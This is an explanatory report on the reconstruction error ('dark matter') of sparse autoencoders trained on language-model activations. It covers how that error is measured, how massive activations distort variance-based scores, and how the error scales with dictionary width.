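# What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained: the structure of their reconstruction error

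## Sparse autoencoders and the part of an activation they miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope each direction represents something a person can name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe what happens inside neural networks in terms people can understand. In practice, the sum doesn't fully match the original state. Researchers call the difference the reconstruction error, or dark matter, and have not settled what it contains.

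### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token, called the activation and written $x$. In GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, $d$ is 768; in the larger models discussed below, it is a few thousand. Most work on reconstruction error takes $x$ from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

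The linear representation hypothesis proposes better units. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and on this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_n y_n$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, noted in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier statements of the hypothesis, including his own team's, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that features that occur together add up, and that a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. SAEs assume both claims, but Olah regards linear behaviour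 as the deeper one, and a two-dimensional feature could still satisfy it.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. In the proposed solution, called superposition, features outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, then measuring along its own direction gives $t$ and measuring along either of the others gives $-t/2$. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no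 method can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the features in advance. It has two steps, an encoder that computes strengths and a decoder that adds up directions:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

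Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Each of the $m$ entries of $f(x)$ is the value of one latent, and $m$ is much larger than $d$. Each latent's direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and these columns together form the dictionary. The equations follow *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the most detailed study of the error so far. Other papers, such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), don't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder, which makes no difference in principle because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb that term.

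Many papers call the units of the dictionary "features". This report calls them "latents" because a unit does not always match a feature of the network, and interpretability researchers want to find out whether it does.

An SAE's width, $m$, is its number of latents, and its $L_0$ is the average number of latents that are active, meaning nonzero, on a token. The most widely used SAEs for GPT-2 small have a width of 24,576, which, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, is about 32 times the model's dimension. Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 latents, of which some 60, or roughly one in 270, are active on a typical token. Anthropic trained a much wider SAE, with 34 million latents, on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of them were ever active. Whoever trains an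 SAE chooses its width, so the width is not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the Gemma Scope release that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

Much of the design effort has gone into $\sigma$. The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and added a penalty on the total size of the latents. The penalty had an unwelcome side effect, because training could reduce it by shrinking every strength below its proper value. Two later designs avoid most of this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so that $L_0$ equals $k$ by construction. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and passes an entry through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold:

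$$\sigma(z)_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Training then minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(f(x))$$

where the first part is the squared length of what the reconstruction misses and $S$ is a charge for using many latents. In a TopK SAE $S$ is zero, since the activation function already fixes the count. In a JumpReLU SAE it is the number of active latents times a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher sets higher to get a sparser result.

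Without a limit on how many latents are active, a ReLU dictionary with $2d$ latents, one for each direction along each coordinate axis, could reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the latents would be as hard to interpret as the original neurons. Sparsity can make the latents interpretable, but it introduces some reconstruction error. The encoder adds more error because it is a single linear map followed by $\sigma$, and slower methods that search for the best combination of directions can often reconstruct $x$ more closely. Designers have kept the simple encoder partly on the argument that the network itself might be unable to use a representation that takes an elaborate search to read. Shi and colleagues note that the proponents of this argument did not test it.

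### Scoring the leftover

The error vector is the activation minus its reconstruction:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

It has $d$ entries, like $x$, and there is a fresh one for every token. To sum up an SAE in one figure, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared length of the error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

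Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than outputting $\bar{x}$ for every token.

FVU is $1 - R^2$ when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is treated as a prediction of $x$. $R^2$ is the usual score for a regression, which is a formula fitted to predict one quantity from others. To compute it, one divides the total squared error of the predictions by the total squared error from always guessing the average, then subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average. The score can fall below 0 on data that wasn't used in the fitting. $R^2$ is also used to score regressions that try to predict the error vector from the activation.

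When a regression predicts a vector, there is more than one way to compute a single $R^2$, and the results can be very different. Engels and colleagues compute $R^2$ for each coordinate of the error and take the unweighted average. Shi and colleagues caution that this average need not equal the share of the total variance that the regression explains. Suppose an error vector had two coordinates, with variances 99 and 1, and a regression predicted the second perfectly and the first not at all. The average $R^2$ would be 0.5, but the regression would explain only 1 percent of the total variance.

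### A worked example

Take an activation with three numbers, built from three features whose directions are the three coordinate axes. The strengths are 6, 3 and 2, so

$$x = (6, 3, 2)$$

and its squared length is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49. Suppose the dictionary has latents for the first two features and none for the third, and that all offsets are zero. The encoder computes strengths of 6 and 3, and the decoder returns $\hat{x} = (6, 3, 0)$. The error is $e = (0, 0, 2)$, with squared length 4, and the SAE has missed 4/49 of the squared length, or about 8 percent. (In plain length the error looks bigger: 2 against 7, or 29 percent.) This is the score for a single token. FVU averages over many tokens, and it measures the activations from their mean instead of from zero.

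A stricter sparsity limit can increase the error without any change to the dictionary. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep only the strength of 6, leaving an error of $(0, 3, 2)$. The missed share would rise to 13/49, about 27 percent, even though the dictionary has a direction for the second feature.

Here the error points straight at the missing feature, but only because the directions are perpendicular. Under superposition they are not. Let the third feature point along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, so that it overlaps with the first. With the same three strengths the activation becomes

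$$x = (7.2, 3, 1.6)$$

The encoder now computes 7.2 for the first latent, because part of the third feature lies along its direction. The reconstruction is $(7.2, 3, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0, 1.6)$. The missed share has dropped to about 4 percent, an improvement by that measure, even though the SAE still has no latent for the third feature and now overstates the first by a fifth. The error also no longer points along the third feature's direction. That feature contributes $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$ to the error, the overstatement contributes $(-1.2, 0, 0)$, and the first coordinates cancel, so neither contribution can be recovered from the error vector alone. In this toy case we can check the result against the true features, which are never available for a trained language model.

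Some of the work on reconstruction error concerns transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces an activation from itself.

### Where the name comes from, and why the leftover matters

Olah proposed the dark-matter analogy in July 2024, in a note in the same Anthropic collection, to describe features that SAEs had not found rather than reconstruction error. His team had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features in Claude, Anthropic's language model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. Olah inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, each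 correspondingly rare in the training text. He suggested that these rare features might be the vast majority and that some might never be found. He was using "dark matter" in its older astronomical sense of matter that nobody can observe directly but whose effects can be detected.

The note is meant to be read like remarks at a lab meeting. Its argument assumes that a fact Claude can state has its own feature, but the model might instead assemble the fact from more general features.

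Within a year, "dark matter" had taken on a newer meaning. Engels and colleagues use it for the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Olah's team, discusses reconstruction errors and dark matter under a single heading. Shi and colleagues record this newer sense, dark matter as the error vector, in their survey. The two meanings overlap but are not the same. A rare feature that no latent captures adds to the error only on the few tokens where it is active, so an SAE could have a very small average error and still lack most of a model's features. Conversely, a large error might contain no features.

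The error matters little for many purposes. Someone who needs a single latent to detect a single topic, for example, can ignore the rest of the activation. The error becomes a problem for the more ambitious programme that Engels and colleagues describe, which aims to break a network down into programs ("circuits") and the variables ("features") that those programs operate on. The later layers of the network receive all of $x$, including the error, so any variable in the error can affect the output without appearing in the account. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the error back at each of the 26 layers of one Gemma model, with 425,984 latents in total. The model's outputs then match the original exactly, but only because of the unexplained vector added at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly call the circuits they find only a partial description of the computation. The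 error also weakens negative findings, because a model may have a feature for a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

The makeup of the error determines how serious the gap is and whether wider dictionaries would close it. There are four main candidates, and a single error vector may contain all of them. Absent features are features of the network that have no latent in the dictionary, either because the dictionary is too narrow or because the feature appeared too rarely in training. A dense component is a part of the activation that no small set of directions can express, and it might be noise or something the network uses. Introduced error occurs when the SAE has learned a feature but gets its direction or strength wrong, as with the overstated 7.2 in the example. Curved features form a circle or another curved shape in activation space, as the days of the week appear to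 do in some models, and a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate such a shape piece by piece.

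## What "percent unexplained" measures

Published figures for how much sparse autoencoders leave unexplained range from 0.04 percent to about 75 percent. Much of that spread comes from what researchers chose to count rather than how well their dictionaries worked.

### Three shares that sound alike

Shi and colleagues list the figures that various papers have published for dark matter and find three different quantities among them.

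| What researchers count | Out of | Published figure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance that the SAE misses | All variance at one layer | At most 35% | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence on paths through an error node | All influence from input to output in a circuit graph | 39% | An 18-layer research model |
| Prompts whose graph did not satisfy the researchers | All prompts they tried | About three quarters | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

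The variance figure comes from three SAEs of different widths that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving at most 35 percent unexplained. The path figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, whose circuit graphs trace how latents influence one another and the output. Error nodes in these graphs represent whatever the latents fail to reproduce. The prompt figure is a judgement by Anthropic researchers, who called it hard to quantify precisely.

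None of these numbers can be calculated from another. Variance weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use it. Path influence weights a direction by its downstream effect, and the share lost to error nodes compounds along a path. If 20 percent of the influence arriving at every latent came from error nodes, 80 percent of the influence on one-step paths would avoid error nodes, but only 51 percent of the influence on three-step paths would ($0.8^3$). Two graphs with equally good latents could therefore score very differently because one has longer paths. The numbers also describe errors in different vectors. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders, so their error nodes hold the part of a layer's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet figure concerns the activation itself.

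The share of prompts that yield satisfying graphs is an even less direct measure of reconstruction error. A researcher might be satisfied with a graph that has many large error nodes if it shows the one step she cares about, and she might find a nearly complete graph too tangled to read.

Even two variance figures may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues also list a floor that Engels and colleagues extrapolated for very wide dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B. Like the Claude 3 Sonnet figure, it is a share of activation variance, but the model, layer and dictionaries are different. Comparisons are also difficult because a few unusual tokens can supply nearly all the variance.

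### Massive activations

Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so extreme values dominate it. Suppose 99 activations out of 100 lie 20 units from the average activation and one lies 1,000 units away. The 99 add 99 × 400 = 39,600 to the total squared distance, and the one adds 1,000,000. An SAE that reconstructed the extreme activation perfectly and returned the average for each of the other 99 would explain 96 percent of the variance.

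Language models do produce such tokens. At a few positions, often the first in a text, a few coordinates of the activation take enormous values, called massive activations. Early layers write these values, and the model uses them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of their own meaning. Because the same coordinates are large each time, the extreme activations lie in roughly the same direction. That direction becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

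Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters for SAE scores. They trained TopK SAEs on middle-layer activations for each of ten language models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs had 64 active latents and a width of four times the model's dimension, and were trained using five million tokens of Wikipedia text cut into passages of at most 128 tokens. PC1 accounted for between 70 percent (in Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9 percent (in Qwen) of the variance, and for at least 93 percent in seven of the ten models.

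This concentration develops during training. In randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for about 4 to 5 percent of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, it accounts for 10 percent after the first layer and 93 percent three layers later.

### Splitting the score in two

Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $w_1$ its share of the variance. Any error vector splits into a part along $v_1$ and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of $x - \bar{x}$. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. Writing $V$ for the total variance, the squared error along PC1 is $w_1 V \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ and the squared error outside it is $(1 - w_1) V \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$, where each FVU is the missed share of that part alone.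 Adding the two and dividing by $V$ gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

In their experiments the SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly: less than 0.3 percent of the error lay along it. Dropping the first term leaves

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. For GPT-2, $w_1 = 0.970$, so the factor is 1/0.030, or about 33. The SAE's total FVU is 0.0044, meaning that it explains 99.6 percent of the variance, but multiplying by 33 gives a content FVU of about 0.15. The measured value was slightly lower, at 0.141, because $w_1$ was 0.9685 on the test tokens, and when $w_1$ is this close to 1, a difference in the third decimal place is enough to lower the factor to 31.7.

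Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Its SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance and miss 33 percent of the content variance, a ratio of about 890. Results for six of the models, on held-out text, were:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
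| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU in the table, and the Gemma 2 9B SAEs have the highest, about 180 times as high. But the Qwen SAEs are the worst on content FVU, where the Gemma 2 9B SAEs are third best. Differences in total FVU between models therefore mostly reflect differences in their massive activations.

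The image model DINOv2 allows a more direct check because its massive values can be moved elsewhere. With unmodified activations, PC1 held 96 percent of the variance, and SAEs had a total FVU of 1.3 percent and a content FVU of 34 percent. Delisle and Tan then redirected the neurons responsible for the massive values into an extra token that the SAE did not have to reconstruct. PC1's share fell to 4 percent, and total FVU rose to 41 percent, while content FVU rose only to 43 percent.

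Across the language models, the standard SAEs left between 12 and 33 percent of the content variance unexplained. They had still learned a good deal. In GPT-2, the SAE left 14 percent unexplained, while Delisle and Tan's reconstruction from principal components left 36 percent, even with the best 64 components chosen for each token. SAEs may be able to do better than the 12 to 33 percent, since these dictionaries are small. The one for GPT-2 has 3,072 latents, an eighth of the width of the most widely used GPT-2 SAEs. But doubling its width only lowered content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent, so the small dictionary does not account for all of the error.

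### Removing the direction before training

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, is simple. They estimate $v_1$ from a sample of activations, subtract the PC1 part from every activation, and train the SAE on what remains. When they use the SAE, they add the PC1 part back, unaltered:

$$\hat{x} = (\text{SAE reconstruction of the rest}) + \big(v_1^\top (x - \bar{x})\big)\, v_1$$

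The first term includes the average activation $\bar{x}$. The language model still receives the large values its attention sinks need, and the SAE no longer has to represent them.

In Qwen, bypass cut content FVU by about a third, from 33 to 22 percent. In the other models, content FVU fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent of its earlier value. With bypass, replacing the activation with its reconstruction during a forward pass also increased prediction error less than before, by 44 percent less in Qwen and 0.6 to 10.6 percent less in the other models.

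Bypass stores one extra number per token, so part of the gain could come from that alone. When Delisle and Tan allowed only 63 latents plus the PC1 number, Qwen kept 99 percent of its gain and the three other models they tested kept 68 to 80 percent. The gain is better explained by PC1 using up latents needed for other information. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for the content. In Qwen, even ordinary tokens used about 27 latents this way, compared with three in GPT-2, and this probably accounts for much of Qwen's larger gain.

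An SAE can use 63 latents to represent one direction because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are. Suppose PC1 points along $(1, 0)$ and the SAE must reconstruct $(12, 0)$. It could use one latent along $(1, 0)$ with strength 12, or two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with strength 10, whose second coordinates cancel. Infinitely many such combinations give zero error, and each training run finds a different one.

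These combinations distort rankings of latents by importance. Deleting one of the two latents in the example changes the reconstruction to $(6, 8)$ or $(6, -8)$, which adds a large error in a direction unrelated to PC1. This error worsens the model's predictions, so the deleted latent looks important. In the five worst-affected models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important latents had a close match in a second training run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents. Across all the affected models, bypass raised the figure for the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent.

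When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on strength to the GPT-2 SAEs, matches among the top 50 latents rose from 6 to 95 percent, but content FVU stayed at 13.9 percent. Most of GPT-2's content error therefore has a cause other than irreproducible top latents.

Bypass also leaves PC1 itself unexplained, and "content" may be too generous a name for everything outside PC1. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's PC1 value with the average value at its position in the text barely changed the model's predictions, so PC1 seems to carry little information about the text in those models. In Qwen, the same replacement severely damaged the predictions. Massive activations also still affect the content score. In Qwen, the tokens that have them are about 2 percent of the total but contribute roughly a quarter of the content error. On the remaining tokens, the standard SAE's content FVU was 28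 percent.

### Where the correction applies

Multiplying an older result by the model's dominance factor, $w_1$, would usually give the wrong correction. Delisle and Tan tested 44 SAEs from public collections on Wikipedia passages, and for many of them the two scores were nearly equal.

Content FVU was noticeably higher than total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, a later Google DeepMind collection for the Gemma 3 models. Delisle and Tan tested only its SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, where the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was about 2.1 to 2.2 at two layers and 1.35 at a third. One SAE with about 16,000 latents, for example, left 12 percent of the total variance and 27 percent of the content variance unexplained. In the original Gemma Scope, the ratio was mostly between 1.04 and 1.06, but it reached 1.25 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. In Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B,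 it was between 1.02 and 1.06.

The way researchers prepare the activations accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, so no token can dominate. One of these SAEs had a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extreme activations from training. When the test also excluded tokens with such activations, the ratio was about 1.03 at early and middle layers.

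Qwen Scope also shows how the shortcut can fail when the extreme tokens are left in. One SAE at layer 7 had a total FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always returning the average. PC1 held 99.71 percent of the variance, so the shortcut gives a dominance factor of about 345, but the measured ratio was 175. The shortcut assumes that the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, but this SAE had not been trained on such tokens, and about half of its error lay along PC1.

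The value of $w_1$ also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds about 93 percent of the variance at layer 12 and 11 percent at the last layer, so the factor falls from about 14 to 1.1.

Which tokens a study includes can matter even more. Dropping the first position of each passage reduces PC1's share from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and the factor falls to about 1.04 or less in both models. Applying GPT-2's factor of 32 to a study that skips the first token would therefore overstate the content error about thirtyfold. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share falls only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, because its massive activations are not confined to the first token.

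Even the length of the test passages changes the result. Delisle and Tan scored one public SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths:

| Passage length (tokens) | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

First tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so their massive activations account for less of the variance. Every row uses the same SAE, but the reported error grows fivefold while the content error falls slightly.

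When nobody has measured $w_1$, the total FVU still gives a rough check on an older figure. If an SAE reconstructs PC1 well and does no worse on the content than returning the average, its content FVU can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the total FVU. A total FVU of 0.004 allows a ratio as high as 250. At the 35 percent that the Claude 3 Sonnet figure allows, the ratio could be at most about 2.9. Outside researchers can't narrow this down further because the model is proprietary.

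Engels and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Delisle and Tan's nearest measurements are the ratios of 1.25 and 1.56, the second from the neighbouring layer. These ratios are a guide to how far massive activations might distort the scores at such layers, but correcting the scores would require $w_1$ for the same layer and tokens that Engels and colleagues used.

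## How the error changes as dictionaries grow

Doubling the width of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE reduced its content error only slightly, but in principle a wide enough dictionary could remove almost all of the error. With enough latents, any given activation would have one pointing almost exactly along it, and that latent alone could reconstruct it. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation because it would be a list of possible activations. The number of latents it needs also grows exponentially with the dimension of the activations. In practice, it matters more how fast the error falls over the widths that people can train.

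### A power law plus a constant

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how reconstruction error changes with dictionary size in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and smaller models in the GPT-4 family. They trained TopK SAEs of many widths, up to 16 million latents. They report error as FVU on activations rescaled to equal length.

They expected a power law, in which the error is proportional to $m^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$. Under a power law every doubling of the width $m$ removes the same fraction of the error, and the error approaches zero. The data fitted substantially better with a constant added:

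$$\text{FVU}(m) \approx c + A\,m^{-a}$$

The constant $c$ is the amount of error that remains no matter how wide the SAE is. It surprised Gao and colleagues because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly.

They also fitted width and sparsity together. For GPT-4, with $k$ active latents per token, the fit gives

$$c = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}, \qquad a = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

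With $k = 32$, the floor is 0.20 and the exponent is 0.16. At 16 million latents, the part that depends on width is about 0.10, so a fully trained SAE of that size would have an FVU of about 0.30, and the floor would account for two-thirds of it. The actual SAE was not fully trained, for lack of computing power. Raising $k$ to 256 lowers the floor only to 0.17 but raises the exponent to 0.25, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. The formula holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation.

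At $k = 32$, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew.

### Training on pure noise

Gao and colleagues tested what might cause a floor by training SAEs on vectors of 768 random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which contain no features to find. With $k = 32$, the error fell as a power of dictionary width with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations, which have the same dimension. If each exponent applied to the whole error, halving the error would take a dictionary 14 times as wide for GPT-2 and about 33 million times as wide for the noise.

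They suggest that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure. As the dictionary grows, the error on highly structured components would fall quickly, while the error on noise would barely fall. An error that scales with dictionary width with an exponent of −0.04 shrinks by only 15 percent when the width increases 64-fold, so it is hard to distinguish from a constant error using a handful of SAEs.

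The control shows that noise alone could produce an apparent floor. It doesn't show that activations contain noise, since anything a sparse dictionary represents poorly could have the same effect. The control also shows that width reduces error even when there is nothing to learn. A wider dictionary offers more combinations of $k$ latents, and some will happen to lie closer to any given vector. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare SAEs of different widths on reconstruction error alone.

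### What each widening buys

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to seven Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs have between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, and at each width the researchers took the one with $L_0$ closest to 60. Their fit is

$$\text{FVU}(m) = 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

where $m$ is the raw number of latents. For the narrowest SAE, $16{,}384^{-0.317}$ is 0.0461. Multiplying by 2.708 gives 0.125, and adding the floor gives an FVU of 0.311. The same calculation gives 0.251 at 131,072 latents and 0.219 at 1,048,576.

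The first eightfold widening therefore removes 6.0 percentage points of unexplained variance, and the second removes 3.1. Each removes 48 percent of the error remaining above the floor. A third, to 8.4 million latents, would remove another 1.6 points. The floor makes up 85 percent of the million-latent SAE's error. A dictionary with a billion latents would still leave 19 percent of the variance unexplained.

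The floor of 0.186 is close to the 0.189 that the GPT-4 formula gives for $k = 60$. This may be a coincidence, since the models, layers, SAE designs and preparation of the activations all differ. Massive activations on first tokens, at least, did not inflate the Gemma scores, because Engels and colleagues skipped the first 200 tokens of every text.

### The same contexts stay hard

The same drop in average error can come from different changes across tokens. Suppose a narrow SAE has a squared error of 10 on each of 100 tokens, and a wider one lowers the average to 8. The wider SAE might have an error of 8 on every token, or it might gain latents for features that occur on 20 of the tokens, reconstruct those tokens perfectly, and still have an error of 10 on the other 80.

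Engels and colleagues looked at individual tokens to see how the error falls in practice. For each pair among the seven SAEs, they predicted the wider SAE's squared error on a token by multiplying the narrower SAE's squared error by a single number $c^*$, the same for all tokens:

$$\lVert e_{\text{wide}} \rVert^2 \approx c^* \lVert e_{\text{narrow}} \rVert^2$$

The $R^2$ of these predictions was high throughout, although it declined as the gap between the two widths grew. Widening an SAE therefore shrinks its errors roughly in proportion, and narrow and wide SAEs reconstruct mostly the same contexts badly. Adding the size of the narrow SAE's nonlinear error (the part that the best affine map from the activation can't predict) to the prediction reduced the unexplained variation in the wide SAE's errors by at most 5 percent.

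Comparing SAEs of neighbouring widths gives weak evidence here. Between 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the fitted FVU falls only from 0.311 to 0.286, so 92 percent of the average error remains, and the two SAEs would have similar errors almost regardless of what the new latents represented. Comparing the narrowest and widest SAEs is more informative, but even then 71 percent of the average error remains. Engels and colleagues attribute the similarity to components of the error that hardly change with width, but a component that declined very slowly would produce much the same result.

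Some of the persistence may have ordinary causes. The squared error isn't divided by the squared length of the activation, so tokens with long activations tend to have large errors under any SAE. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that more features are active there.

Whatever the cause of this result, a researcher considering a wide SAE can first train a narrow one, which takes less compute, to learn which contexts will remain difficult to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues suggest testing new SAE designs in the same way.

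### How firm is the floor?

The widest SAE in the Gemma fit still has an FVU of about 0.22, so 0.186 is an extrapolation. To see how much that value depends on the form of the curve, one can draw a pure power law, with no floor, through the first and last points of the fitted curve. The power law's exponent is −0.084.

| Width | FVU with a floor | FVU without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
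| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.261 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 8.4 million (extrapolated) | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| 1.07 billion (extrapolated) | 0.190 | 0.123 |

Within the range of trained SAEs, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point. At 8.4 million latents, the curve without a floor has dropped below 0.186. The evidence for the floor is therefore a slight bend in seven measurements, and factors other than the content of the activations can affect a bend of that size.

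The seven SAEs have roughly, but not exactly, the same sparsity ($L_0$). If the GPT-4 formula roughly holds here, raising $k$ from 60 to 71 at 131,072 latents would lower FVU by one percentage point, as much as the gap between the curves.

Training time also affects how the error changes with width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving grows with its width $m$, roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so an SAE 64 times as wide needs 12 to 15 times as many tokens. Google DeepMind varied the training budget with width in Gemma Scope, but Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Geometric Wall* that trends across the collection compare SAEs that were not trained equally close to convergence. If the widest SAEs are further from convergence than the narrow ones, their errors are higher than they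 would be after more training, which flattens the curve independently of any property of Gemma.

Even a real floor would depend on the method as much as on the model. The GPT-4 fit shows that it varies with the number of active latents. On GPT-2 small, with 128 active latents, Gao and colleagues found that error fell faster with width for the TopK activation function than for ReLU. When Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best strengths, total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent. The figure of 0.186 is for JumpReLU SAEs with about 60 active latents, trained in one way on one layer.

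### Differences between layers

Zaher and colleagues extended the measurements to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to fit a curve with a floor. For those layers, the researchers fitted a power law without a floor, which makes the exponent too small if a floor exists.

In both models the exponent was high in the first layers, dipped in the middle and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value for 50 active latents. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from the same relative depth, so their fit may describe one of the easier places to scale an SAE. By contrast, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is near the middle of that model's 42 layers.

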